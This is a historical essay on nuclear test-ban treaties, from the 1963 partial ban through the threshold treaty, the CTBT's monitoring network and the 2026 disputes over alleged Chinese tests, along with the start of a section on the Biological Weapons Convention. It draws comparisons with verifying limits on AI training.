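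On 30 August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first device on 1 September. Within sixty days it had exploded thirty devices in the atmosphere, with a combined yield greater than that of all previous tests. The largest released 57 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests the following spring.

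*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) describes the moratorium as a success that later failed. McDonnell lists three pressures on the talks: uncertainty about verification, domestic demands to resume testing, and competition for public opinion. He concludes from this and two other cases that nuclear cooperation is more likely to last when cheating is hard to conceal. But the moratorium ended when the Soviet government openly announced and carried out tests that it must have prepared in secret. Inspectors looking for explosions would have found nothing until the moratorium was already over.

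### Three inspections or seven

The Geneva conference closed in January 1962, and the talks moved to a disarmament committee of eighteen nations. By then the Soviet government had withdrawn its offer of three inspections a year and insisted that each country rely on its own instruments. In August the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties. One was a comprehensive ban with inspections, and the other banned tests everywhere except underground and required no inspections. Soviet delegates rejected the first because of the inspections and the second because, they said, it "legalized" underground testing.

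Two months later the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In the letters that ended the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both expressed hope for a test ban, which they went on to discuss in the same private correspondence.

They also had a new technical proposal to discuss. At the Pugwash conference in London that September, three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested placing sealed seismic stations, later called "black boxes", on each country's territory to record ground movements automatically. One of the Soviet signatories, Riznichenko, had disputed the Nevada data in 1959. The six scientists thought an international commission with these records would "need to request very few on-site inspections". The Soviet government took up the idea in December. It named three sites and agreed that foreigners could help deliver and replace the boxes, although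 it had refused for a year to admit any foreigners for monitoring. It argued that the boxes made inspections unnecessary, while the Western governments thought they would only reduce the number needed.

On 19 December Khrushchev offered Kennedy two or three inspections a year, believing the Americans had indicated they would accept this. In late October Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had met Fedorov, the leader of the Soviet experts in 1958, whom he knew from Pugwash. Wiesner told him that if the Soviet Union accepted a small number of inspections, the United States could probably lower its demand from twelve. He did not mean that it would go as low as three. Khrushchev also wrote that the American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had mentioned two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev later said that he had persuaded his ministers to accept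 three on the understanding that this would be enough, and that he felt betrayed when the Americans asked for more. In February 1963 the Americans came down to seven, but the two sides got no closer.

Daley observes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert with a seismograph. The history of the American number supports this. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the earlier American figure of twenty to the idea of inspecting a fifth of the unidentified seismic events in the Soviet Union each year, which implies about a hundred such events. Seismologists could estimate how many events they would not be able to identify, but they had no scientific reason to inspect a fifth of them instead of a tenth or a half.

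They also could not say how useful an inspection would be. Suppose that one of a hundred unidentified events is a secret test and that the other side picks events at random to inspect. Three inspections give a 3 per cent chance of visiting the right place, and seven give a 7 per cent chance. The inspectors must then find evidence there. American scientists working on the problem told Congress in March 1963 that inspections had some probability of identifying an explosion, but that they could not evaluate it. They had not yet tried their methods in a field exercise. The government expected to improve the odds by using secret intelligence to choose which events to inspect, but nobody could reliably estimate how much this would help.

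Officials therefore argued on other grounds. William Foster, director of the American arms control agency, said that a country would have to save one or two inspections until the end of the year to deter late cheating, so a quota of three would leave only one for most of the year. Senator Hubert Humphrey told other delegations that the Senate would never ratify a treaty with only three. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was reportedly willing to accept six, and Wiesner thought five would be enough. Khrushchev maintained that inspections had no technical purpose and that he was offering them only to satisfy the Senate. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

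Closing the gap of four inspections a year might not have produced a comprehensive ban, for two reasons. First, the two governments had not agreed on what an inspection would involve. The Americans wanted the inspecting side to choose the event, lead the team and search up to 500 square kilometres for six weeks. Soviet delegates refused to discuss such details until the West accepted their number. Second, the Senate might have rejected a treaty even with seven inspections. In May 1963 Senator Joseph Clark's staff counted at most 57 senators in favour, ten short of the number needed, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, declared the proposal inconsistent with national security.

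The official American explanation was more technical. According to the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a history by the arms control agency, the ban failed because the two countries disagreed about whether seismic signals alone could distinguish explosions from earthquakes. They did disagree about this, but Wiesner himself later blamed political and military conservatism on both sides, and wondered whether the Senate would have accepted a ban with any number of inspections.

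### What the treaty forbids

Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in the early summer of 1963. On 2 July he proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and for the first time he did not also demand a halt to underground tests. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The American delegation included a seismologist, Frank Press, and tried to arrange meetings for him with Soviet colleagues, but heard that they were all out of town or busy. After a few days the Western delegates gave up on a comprehensive ban. The negotiators initialled a treaty on 25 July, working mainly from the Western draft that Soviet delegates had rejected the previous year.

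The core of the treaty is Article I. In the official British text from the foreign ministry, the FCDO (1964), each party promises to forbid and prevent "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" wherever it governs or has control, and to conduct none itself, in either of two cases:

- The explosion takes place in the atmosphere, beyond it (including in outer space) or under water.
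- The explosion takes place in any other environment and causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territory of the state responsible.

The parties also promise not to help anyone else carry out such explosions.

The treaty bans nuclear weapons tests and "any other nuclear explosion", so a monitor does not have to work out what an explosion was for. The Western draft would have allowed some explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, which American nuclear officials hoped to develop. The Soviet delegation refused, and Kennedy gave way. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* recounts that George Ball, the acting secretary of state, explained to Kennedy that it was hard to tell peaceful explosions from weapons tests without additional controls. Dropping the exception meant that instruments could recognise a prohibited act.

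The second case mainly concerns underground tests that leak. A state may test underground as often as it likes, at any yield, as long as the debris stays within its borders. If debris crosses a border, other countries can collect it as evidence of a violation. The clause sets no minimum amount of debris, which left room for argument about small leaks.

The treaty does not limit the number of weapons, the design of new ones or their use in war. It also has no verification provisions. Each government monitors the others with its own national technical means and interprets the evidence itself. A party can withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the United States would feel free to test again without waiting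 three months.

This arrangement removed several disputes that had occupied diplomats since 1958, including who would staff the posts, who would run the control organisation and whether one country could veto its decisions. It also let each government improve its instruments whenever it liked. Under the earlier proposals for fixed posts and quotas, new seismic data had meant reopening the negotiations, as the Americans found in 1959.

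### What a state could detect from outside

The debris, pressure waves and radio signals from an atmospheric test, which the experts of 1958 had described, travel far beyond the country that conducts it. In November 1958, as the Geneva talks were beginning, Senator Albert Gore argued that the United States could police an atmospheric ban with its own instruments. Thirty-four senators made the same claim about the atmosphere and the oceans in a resolution they sponsored in May 1963. Very small tests were harder to detect, but tests of the huge weapons that caused the most alarm were impossible to hide.

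The sound of even a small underwater explosion carries across whole oceans, as the experts of 1958 had concluded. Ships and aircraft could also search for debris, since much of the ocean is open to everyone. But it might not be possible to tell from a distant listening station whose explosion it was, especially on the high seas.

The 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in outer space at any distance from Earth, whereas the American proposal of 1960 had covered space only as far as detection was feasible. In 1959 a technical working group had recommended satellites to detect explosions in space, but the United States did not put the first ones into orbit until the autumn of 1963, after the signing, and the complete system was still three years away. An explosion fairly close to Earth would have been obvious, since an American test called Starfish, 400 kilometres up, had damaged satellites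 a great distance away in 1962. An explosion much further out might have escaped notice.

The governments accepted this gap and the chance of missing a small atmospheric test, probably in part because cheating offered little benefit. A state that wanted to test a small device could do so legally underground, without the cost of sending it into deep space or the risk of getting caught in the atmosphere. The strongest reason to cheat was to test weapons too large to explode underground, but those were the easiest tests to detect in the atmosphere. The underground exemption therefore removed the hardest verification problem and made the rest of the treaty easier to verify.

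### Why both governments accepted it

Fallout gave governments a reason to deal with atmospheric tests first. In 1954, a 15-megaton American test in the Pacific dropped radioactive debris on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* (2017) reports that the Baby Tooth Survey found a marked rise in strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in children born after large-scale testing began. In the treaty's preamble, reproduced in DocsTeach's *Test Ban Treaty*, the governments say they want to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". A partial ban could largely achieve this because contained underground tests release little fallout.

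This explains the shape of the treaty better than its timing, because people had worried about fallout for nine years. Jacobson and Stein also found that the American public took little interest in the negotiations except at a few dramatic moments, although scientists and peace groups followed them closely. The missile crisis explains the timing better. Most analysts Jacobson and Stein consulted considered it an important cause of the change in Soviet policy, perhaps the most important. But the two governments failed to agree on a comprehensive ban the following winter, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial one until late spring. The crisis seems to have made the leaders want an agreement without changing which inspections their governments would accept.

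The right to keep testing underground won the support of the American military and the Senate. The Joint Chiefs, who had opposed the comprehensive draft, supported the partial treaty on condition that the government adopt several safeguards. Kennedy promised the Senate a vigorous underground programme, strong weapons laboratories, better detection equipment and readiness to resume atmospheric tests at once if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The Atomic Energy Commission conducted underground tests while the Senate was considering the treaty. On 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop weapons, because underground tests became routine.

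Neither side gave up much by signing the treaty in 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and Jacobson and Stein think both were close to the theoretical limits of weapon design. The Soviet Union led in very large bombs, which suited its strategy of threatening cities, while the United States led in smaller ones, which it could keep developing through underground tests. Each government could therefore believe that the treaty preserved what it most needed. This would have been less true in 1958, when the United States apparently led in every category.

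Both governments also wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries would have them, and was especially worried about China. The Soviet leadership was worried about West Germany, and by July 1963 it was quarrelling openly with China. The treaty did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. China and France refused to sign, and China exploded its first nuclear device in the atmosphere in October 1964.

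### How much the scientists contributed

Jacobson and Stein think that the United States might never have entered negotiations without the 1958 expert talks, because its government was too divided to adopt a policy otherwise. The experts also gave diplomats a common account of which tests were easy to detect and which were hard. Officials learned from the early talks too, so the Kennedy administration began with people who already understood the technical problems.

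But the talks also created an obstacle. After the experts recommended a single control system, the Soviet government treated it for years as the only agreed basis for a treaty. This made it hard to trade one part of the system for another, such as by accepting fewer inspections in return for more posts. The 1963 treaty used none of that system. Jacobson and Stein, who admired much of the scientists' work, concluded that science can contribute to solving arms control problems but cannot solve them.

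The Pugwash record is similar. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the treaty, but the most specific contribution Jacobson and Stein describe is the proposal for black boxes. It affected the negotiations, as the Soviet government took it up within three months and the West stopped insisting on international supervision of the control posts. In early 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed on three sites for the boxes in each country, though the Americans wanted at least seven in the Soviet Union. But the boxes were meant for underground tests, which the final treaty did not ban, so they were left out of it. At the London meeting, some American scientists said privately that the West would settle for very few inspections. Together with Wiesner's conversation with his Pugwash friend Fedorov, this may have encouraged Khrushchev to make an offer that Washington would not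 accept. Private scientists could propose ideas that governments had not authorised, but they could also give a false impression of what those governments would agree to.

By 1963 American officials believed that they could detect underground explosions in the Soviet Union from stations outside the country as well as they had expected in 1958 to detect them from stations inside it. This large improvement still did not produce a comprehensive ban. The governments instead signed a treaty much like the one Gore had suggested in 1958, before most of the research on detection had begun. The treaty banned a bounded set of largely detectable tests, partly because the negotiators had left out the tests that they could not agree on how to verify.

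## The threshold and comprehensive test bans after 1963

The 1963 treaty put no limit on underground tests, and the superpowers went on conducting them for almost thirty years. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped each underground test at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, or CTBT, bans every nuclear explosion but has not entered into force. The threshold treaty is the closest precedent for a limit on AI training above a set number of FLOP, because in both cases a monitor has to measure the size of a permitted activity. The CTBT is a better case for judging what experts can contribute, because an official group of scientists worked on its monitoring system for more than seventeen years before the negotiations began.

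### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the Soviet government was pressing for a comprehensive ban, but American officials resisted because they doubted they could verify one and worried about the reliability of their stockpile. In March Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed in principle to ban explosions above a yield that they left open. An American delegation flew to Moscow in May for what officials called "technical discussions", expecting to stay a few days. Ifft, the delegation's deputy head, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that it stayed for five weeks and wrote a complete treaty.

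Carl Romney, who had defended the American seismic data in the failed talks of 1959, led the American work on detection. This time scientists from both sides could go to a blackboard during a formal meeting and argue their case. Two university geophysicists sat on the American delegation without representing any agency, and Ifft found them a useful check on official views, "which were not always correct". But he attributes the speed of the talks mainly to the political leaders, who had decided what they wanted before the talks began. The leaders also wanted a treaty ready to sign at their summit that summer. In 1958, by contrast, the scientists had met before their governments knew what they would accept.

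Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, rather than the scientists, chose the limit. Near the end of the talks, the chief American negotiator asked each member of his delegation for a recommendation. Those from the State Department and the arms control agency wanted a lower limit, and those from the Defense Department wanted a higher one. The delegations left the decision to the two leaders, who settled on 150 kilotons and signed the treaty on 3 July. The limit constrained both countries. By Ifft's count, the Soviet Union had conducted at least 24 tests above it, and the United States at least 13, in the few years before it took effect in 1976. Still, the Americans gave up less by accepting it than they would have a decade earlier, because multi-megaton tests no longer seemed necessary and large tests in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas.

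Peaceful nuclear explosions complicated the negotiations again, as they had in 1963. The Soviet Union set off 124 of them over the years to dig, put out fires at oil wells and study the Earth's crust, and weapons designers could learn something from any such explosion. The negotiators put these explosions in a companion treaty, signed in 1976, which distinguished them from weapons tests by location so that inspectors did not have to judge their purpose. Each country declared its weapons test sites. Any explosion inside a declared site counted as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful, with a limit of 150 kilotons on each single explosion in both cases.

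### Measuring yield through rock

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground test from its seismic magnitude, using the kind of formula that the delegations disagreed about in 1959. A formula that fits one test site may not fit another, because the signal depends on the type of rock around the bomb, the rock's water content and connection to deeper layers, and the path the waves take to stations that may be thousands of kilometres away.

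Under the American formula of 1959, M = 3.65 + log Y, a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of 5.83. Suppose another test site has harder rock, which absorbs less of the blast, so that every explosion there registers 0.3 higher. A 150-kiloton test there would have a magnitude of 6.13, from which an analyst using the original formula would calculate a yield of 300 kilotons. A legal test would then appear to be twice the limit.

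American estimates of Soviet yields were too high. The Soviet test site in Kazakhstan had harder rock than the American site in Nevada, and British seismologists corrected for the difference more effectively than the Americans did, arriving at lower yields. The two allies argued about the estimates for years before experts accepted that the British ones were more accurate.

The negotiators of 1974 had foreseen the problem. Under the treaty's protocol, each country would tell the other the yields and locations of earlier tests in each geologically distinct part of its test sites. It would also describe the geology there, including the rock's porosity, the speed of seismic waves through it and the depth of the water table. With a few known yields from each area, the other side could work out how to estimate yields from seismic signals there. Because even the people who built a device could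 not predict its yield exactly, the two governments also agreed to consult each other about "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" rather than count them as violations.

However, the two governments were to start exchanging data only after both had ratified the treaty. In the United States, conservative newspaper columnists received leaks alleging that the Soviet Union was testing above the limit. American scientists could not refute the charge, because the same measurements supported estimates both above and below the 150-kiloton limit. The accusations made ratification harder, and without ratification neither government received the data that might have settled them.

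Ratification also lacked supporters, because advocates of testing feared that the treaty would lead to a comprehensive ban and advocates of arms control feared that it would delay one. So even with the calibration data, the Senate might not have approved the treaty.

In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to respect the 150-kiloton limit anyway. For the next fourteen years it applied without the verification measures that both had considered essential. Ifft writes that he still does not know whether the Soviet Union exceeded the limit, by accident or on purpose, and that it is unclear how often the United States did so by accident.

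The 1963 treaty had avoided disputes over yield, because fresh debris from an atmospheric test was evidence of a violation whatever the size of the explosion. Under a threshold, a test can be legal at 140 kilotons and illegal at 160, so a measurement error can lead to a false accusation. A threshold agreement therefore needs a margin for error and a way to calibrate the instruments, and the experience of the 1974 treaty suggests that calibration should come before ratification.

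### The joint measurements of 1988

By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, was campaigning for a comprehensive ban. Ronald Reagan, who had cancelled earlier talks on such a ban, offered instead to negotiate further limits on testing step by step if the two countries first improved verification of the threshold treaty and its companion treaty. Gorbachev agreed, and new delegations met in Geneva to rewrite the protocols.

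The Americans wanted to measure yields at the test site itself, with a method called CORRTEX. Very close to a nuclear explosion, the heat and pressure are so extreme that a larger yield produces a faster shock wave, whereas the speed of ordinary sound through rock does not depend on its source. Engineers drill a second hole near the one that holds the bomb and lower a coaxial cable into it. As the shock wave moves towards the surface, it crushes the cable, and scientists calculate the yield from how fast the crushing advances. They don't need to know how the rock between the test site and a distant station affects seismic waves.

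In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other try out its equipment on a real nuclear test. A Soviet team measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and an American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both governments were satisfied with the results. The new protocols required advance notice of every test. They let the other side send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons and measure the yield of tests above 50 kilotons from a second hole. Each country could also gather data on specified tests from three seismic stations in the other's territory, which in the United States were in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington state. Ratification then went smoothly, and both treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990.

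The joint verification experiment is the best evidence in the test-ban record that instruments can secure an agreement. Complaints about verification had blocked the threshold treaty for years, and ratification followed once the experiment resolved them. But American and Soviet leaders had signed the treaty fourteen years earlier, and the experiment could happen only because Gorbachev was willing to let Americans drill a hole beside a Soviet bomb. Reagan also had mixed motives, since work on the old treaties let him put off talks on a comprehensive ban.

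The protocols were of little use because the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1991 and the United States in 1992. By then, Soviet teams had monitored two American tests under the treaty, and American teams had monitored no Soviet ones.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

While governments argued about the yield limit, other scientists were working on how to monitor a ban on all nuclear tests. Experts had continued to meet from time to time at the disarmament conference in Geneva. After one such meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*). Console, an Italian seismologist, was a member of the resulting group.

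The conference created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976 to consider international measures to "detect and to identify seismic events". The group had to specify a monitoring system with a worldwide network of seismic stations, a way to send data between countries, and centres to analyse the data and distribute the results. Nobody asked the group to decide how small a test a government could tolerate missing or how many inspections a country should accept. The 1959 talks had broken down over closely related questions.

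The members came from both Cold War blocs and from countries outside them, including Sweden, India and Egypt. The Soviet Union and Britain did not take part in the first session in August 1976, but both had joined by the end of the fourth session a year later. A Chinese scientist was attending by 1986.

At first the group planned for two levels of data. Each station would routinely send a short report on every signal it detected, giving the arrival time, the amplitude and the main frequency. A station might detect ten or more signals a day. In the 1970s analysts read these figures off the seismograms by eye and sent them by telex, at about 80 bits a second. Other countries would ask for the full recording, which contained far more data, only for events of particular interest. Short reports required more trust than full recordings, because readers had to rely on the analyst's judgement and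 could not repeat the analysis. The Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings in August 1986, in the same period of openness that made the joint experiment possible.

The group tested its ideas in three worldwide trials, mostly using natural earthquakes:

| Trial | Data | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Short reports, mainly sent over the network that weather services use | Experimental international data centres |
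| 1991 | Short reports and full recordings, sent over high-speed links | Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | Real-time data, at first from seismic stations and later from other sensors as well | One prototype centre in Arlington |

More than fifty countries took part in the last trial. The prototype centre received data from over 200 facilities, and its reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events. The trial was still running when the CTBT opened for signature, and the treaty's monitoring organisation in Vienna took over much of what the group had built. Like the trial, its system combines primary and auxiliary seismic stations with a single international data centre. Networks that detect the sound of explosions under water and in the air, and that sample the air for radioactive material, follow the same model. Engineers moved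 the prototype's software to Vienna in stages until early 2002, and many members of the group went to work for the organisation or represented their countries there.

*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification*, a 2017 brief by VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, attributes the group's success partly to its research agenda, which was independent of any negotiation even though the group had a political mandate. The group began when governments had little or no interest in a comprehensive ban, and it kept the idea alive. Dahlman, who chaired it from 1983, concluded that scientists can do such preparatory work even when governments have not committed to negotiate. The group's official status also helped, because states would pay for stations and tests that served a body they had set up.

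VERTIC was arguing for a similar group on nuclear disarmament, and Console was describing his own work, so both had reasons to view the group favorably. But the stations, software and staff that passed to Vienna are solid evidence that it contributed. The group prepared a monitoring system and then had to wait for governments to want it, which is different from the contribution that supporters of the AI comparison usually claim for scientists.

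The leading powers came to want a comprehensive test ban for other reasons. The Cold War had ended, and both superpowers had stopped testing by 1992. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, agreed to extend it indefinitely. *Tried and tested* (Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues, 2025) notes that this decision depended on a political commitment to negotiate a comprehensive test ban. Established nuclear powers could also maintain their weapons with data from past tests and computer simulations. As in 1963, the ban came when the leading powers had less to lose from it.

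VERTIC also found that a group on nuclear disarmament would have a harder task than the seismologists did, because it would have to study many kinds of material, equipment and facilities, some of them highly secret. The seismologists studied one physical signal, and most of their data came from earthquakes, so it wasn't secret. AI researchers looking for a similar subject would need a technical question that is narrow enough to work on for years and does not require data from secret projects.

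### A treaty in operation but not in force

Negotiations on the CTBT began in Geneva in 1994. The conference could adopt a text only by consensus, and its talks ended on 9 August 1996 without agreement. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that supporters then took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that Clinton signed it for the United States two weeks later, with the pen Kennedy had used to sign the 1963 treaty.

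The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) will enter into force only when 44 named states have all ratified it, so each of them has a veto. By October 2026 it had 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), but it still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and the Trump administration has said it will not ask the Senate to reconsider (Arms Control Association, 2025). Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

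The monitoring system works nonetheless. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. The network can detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield, and it recorded all six tests that North Korea has declared. The experts of 1958 thought about 170 posts could reliably monitor explosions of 5 kilotons, ten times as large. They may have been too pessimistic. Console compares their unbuilt system with later networks and thinks it could have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3 instead of 4.

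The verification system for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty still lacks on-site inspections. The treaty sets out an agreed procedure for carrying them out at short notice, but it cannot be used until the treaty enters into force. In earlier talks, diplomats failed to agree on whether to allow three inspections a year or seven.

Even so, no country except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. Ajudeonu and colleagues attribute this to the treaty's near-universal support and its monitoring, which have made testing politically damaging. International law also obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose before they ratify it. It is hard to say how much of the restraint comes from the treaty, because the largest powers had already stopped testing before the negotiations and had little need to start again.

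### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The CTBT bans nuclear explosions in almost the same words as the 1963 treaty, but it does not define an explosion or set a minimum yield. In a nuclear weapon, splitting atoms release neutrons that can split more atoms. The reaction is subcritical and dies out if each round of splitting is smaller than the last, or supercritical and grows if each round is larger.

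The United States sought a "true zero yield" treaty, according to a statement of its position in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Status of Negotiations*. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that all the negotiating parties understood the ban to cover any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. The ban therefore allows subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out, but prohibits hydronuclear experiments, which go just past the critical point and release very little nuclear energy.

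Critics of the treaty dispute that every country understands it to ban tests of any yield. An American commission unanimously recommended that, before the Senate reconsidered the treaty, the government should get the five recognised nuclear powers to agree on exactly which tests it permits and bans. According to the essay *#WTH A new nuclear arms race?*, this never happened, and these countries still differ over how much yield the treaty allows. Both accounts could be partly right, since the negotiators may have agreed on zero yield in 1996 and a government could later adopt a looser reading without telling anyone. Other countries would have trouble noticing, because the ban covers any test with a self-sustaining chain reaction, while the international monitoring network reliably detects only explosions with yields above about 500 tonnes.

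This gap became a political issue on 30 October 2025, when Donald Trump said he had told the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The United States then voted against a General Assembly resolution on the CTBT for the first time, and no other country joined it. If Russia and China conduct only subcritical experiments, the United States already tests on an equal basis. If they conduct very small supercritical tests, equal testing would mean doing what the United States has long regarded as banned. The *#WTH* essay argues that equal testing in this second case would hardly be a step towards an arms race. The Arms Control Association fears that a return to testing would lead other countries to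 follow.

American officials made their accusation against China more specific in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and prepared for others "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He said that one test took place on 22 June 2020 and that China had used decoupling to hide its tests. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that another official, Christopher Yeaw, later put the event's magnitude at about 2.75 but declined to say how large the explosion was.

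On the day of DiNanno's speech, Floyd said that his network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion. A Chinese ambassador cited this as a refutation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But nobody would expect the network to recognise such a small explosion, so the lack of a detection could not rule out a Chinese test. On 17 February Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart and both far below 500 tonnes, but that its data could not establish what had caused them.

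NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, examined the signal independently. It found strong compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their path, and weaker shear waves, which move it from side to side. Explosions tend to produce this pattern, but an earthquake can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Hoover Institution analysts point out that the American and international accounts do not necessarily conflict, since American officials may have information from other sources. If so, they have not published enough of it for others to check.

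Decoupling works, but it muffles the seismic signal by less than the factor of 300 that alarmed scientists in 1959. According to a 2012 National Academies report cited by Liang, the largest recorded reduction was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the expected reduction in hard rock, where China has conducted its tests, is only a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton explosion in a rock cavity might therefore look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Seismologists may be able to detect explosions that small at known test sites by comparing new signals with recordings of past tests. They would still have to show that the source was nuclear, since chemical explosives can produce a signal of the same size. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to study how to detect decoupled tests (NNSA 2026).

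How much a missed test would matter depends on its purpose. Ifft cites a common definition of effective verification as the ability to detect militarily or politically significant cheating in time to respond. According to the 2012 report, tests below 100 tons could help a country check the safety of its weapons and develop simple low-yield ones, and tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help it improve more advanced designs. An experiment barely above the critical point would teach it much less. The network can detect most militarily significant tests, though perhaps not a decoupled one of several hundred tons. The political part of the definition is harder to satisfy, because even an event too small for the network to identify can be used to argue for ending the restraint that the treaty was meant to make permanent. Yeaw did so in August 2026, arguing that the suspected Chinese tests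 justify American preparations to resume testing (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

A nuclear explosion is therefore less clearly defined than people usually assume when they compare nuclear testing with AI. Large explosions are unmistakable, but near zero yield, governments need a definition of an explosion as well as instruments to detect one, and a test looks much like legal research in the same tunnels.

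Instruments at the test sites could narrow the uncertainty, as they did in 1988. Arms control groups proposed voluntary confidence-building measures at the sites in 2005, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature. The Star Tribune reported that in February 2026 American officials asked China to allow seismic stations as close to its Lop Nur test site as the United States allows near its Nevada site. By October the two governments were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

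## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without means of detection

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since March 1975, but its parties have no agreed way to check on each other, whereas the comprehensive test ban has a monitoring network but has never entered into force. The convention bans a whole class of weapons and has 189 states parties, according to the United Nations disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*. So governments will sometimes sign a treaty they cannot verify. The Soviet Union was one of the first to sign, and then ran a secret biological weapons programme for two decades.

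### A ban that depends on purpose

Under Article I of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological … Weapons* (U.S. Department of State), each party promises never to develop, make, store or obtain germs or toxins if their kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also gives up weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The same culture of anthrax can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. An inspector who found one would have to ask why it was there and whether the amount fitted the explanation. Monitors of the 1963 treaty did not face this question, because that treaty banned nuclear explosions whatever their purpose.

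Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher writing in VERTIC's bulletin *Trust & Verify* in July 2025, traces it to committees that prepared the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. They wanted to ban chemical weapons without banning the chemical industry. They rejected a list of forbidden substances because scientific advances would soon make it obsolete, and they also rejected definitions based on toxicity or chemical structure. A ban on a purpose does not become obsolete as science advances, but no instrument can detect a purpose. Monitors can check a compute threshold for AI by counting operations, but the threshold becomes obsolete as algorithms improve.

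Britain's original draft of the convention included on-site verification and a ban on research. American and Soviet negotiators deleted both, according to testimony to the US Congress by a historian of the Soviet programme (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Under the final text, a party that suspects a violation can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the convention, partly because it considered the controls inadequate.

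The United States could accept such a weak text because it had already given up the weapons. In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare unconditionally, without waiting for a treaty or a Soviet promise. American diplomats argued that many states kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attack and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others would do the same. They thought biological weapons presented "less intractable problems". Canada, Sweden and Britain said they had no biological weapons. Several of the convention's supporters therefore had even less to lose than the nuclear powers did when they signed test bans.

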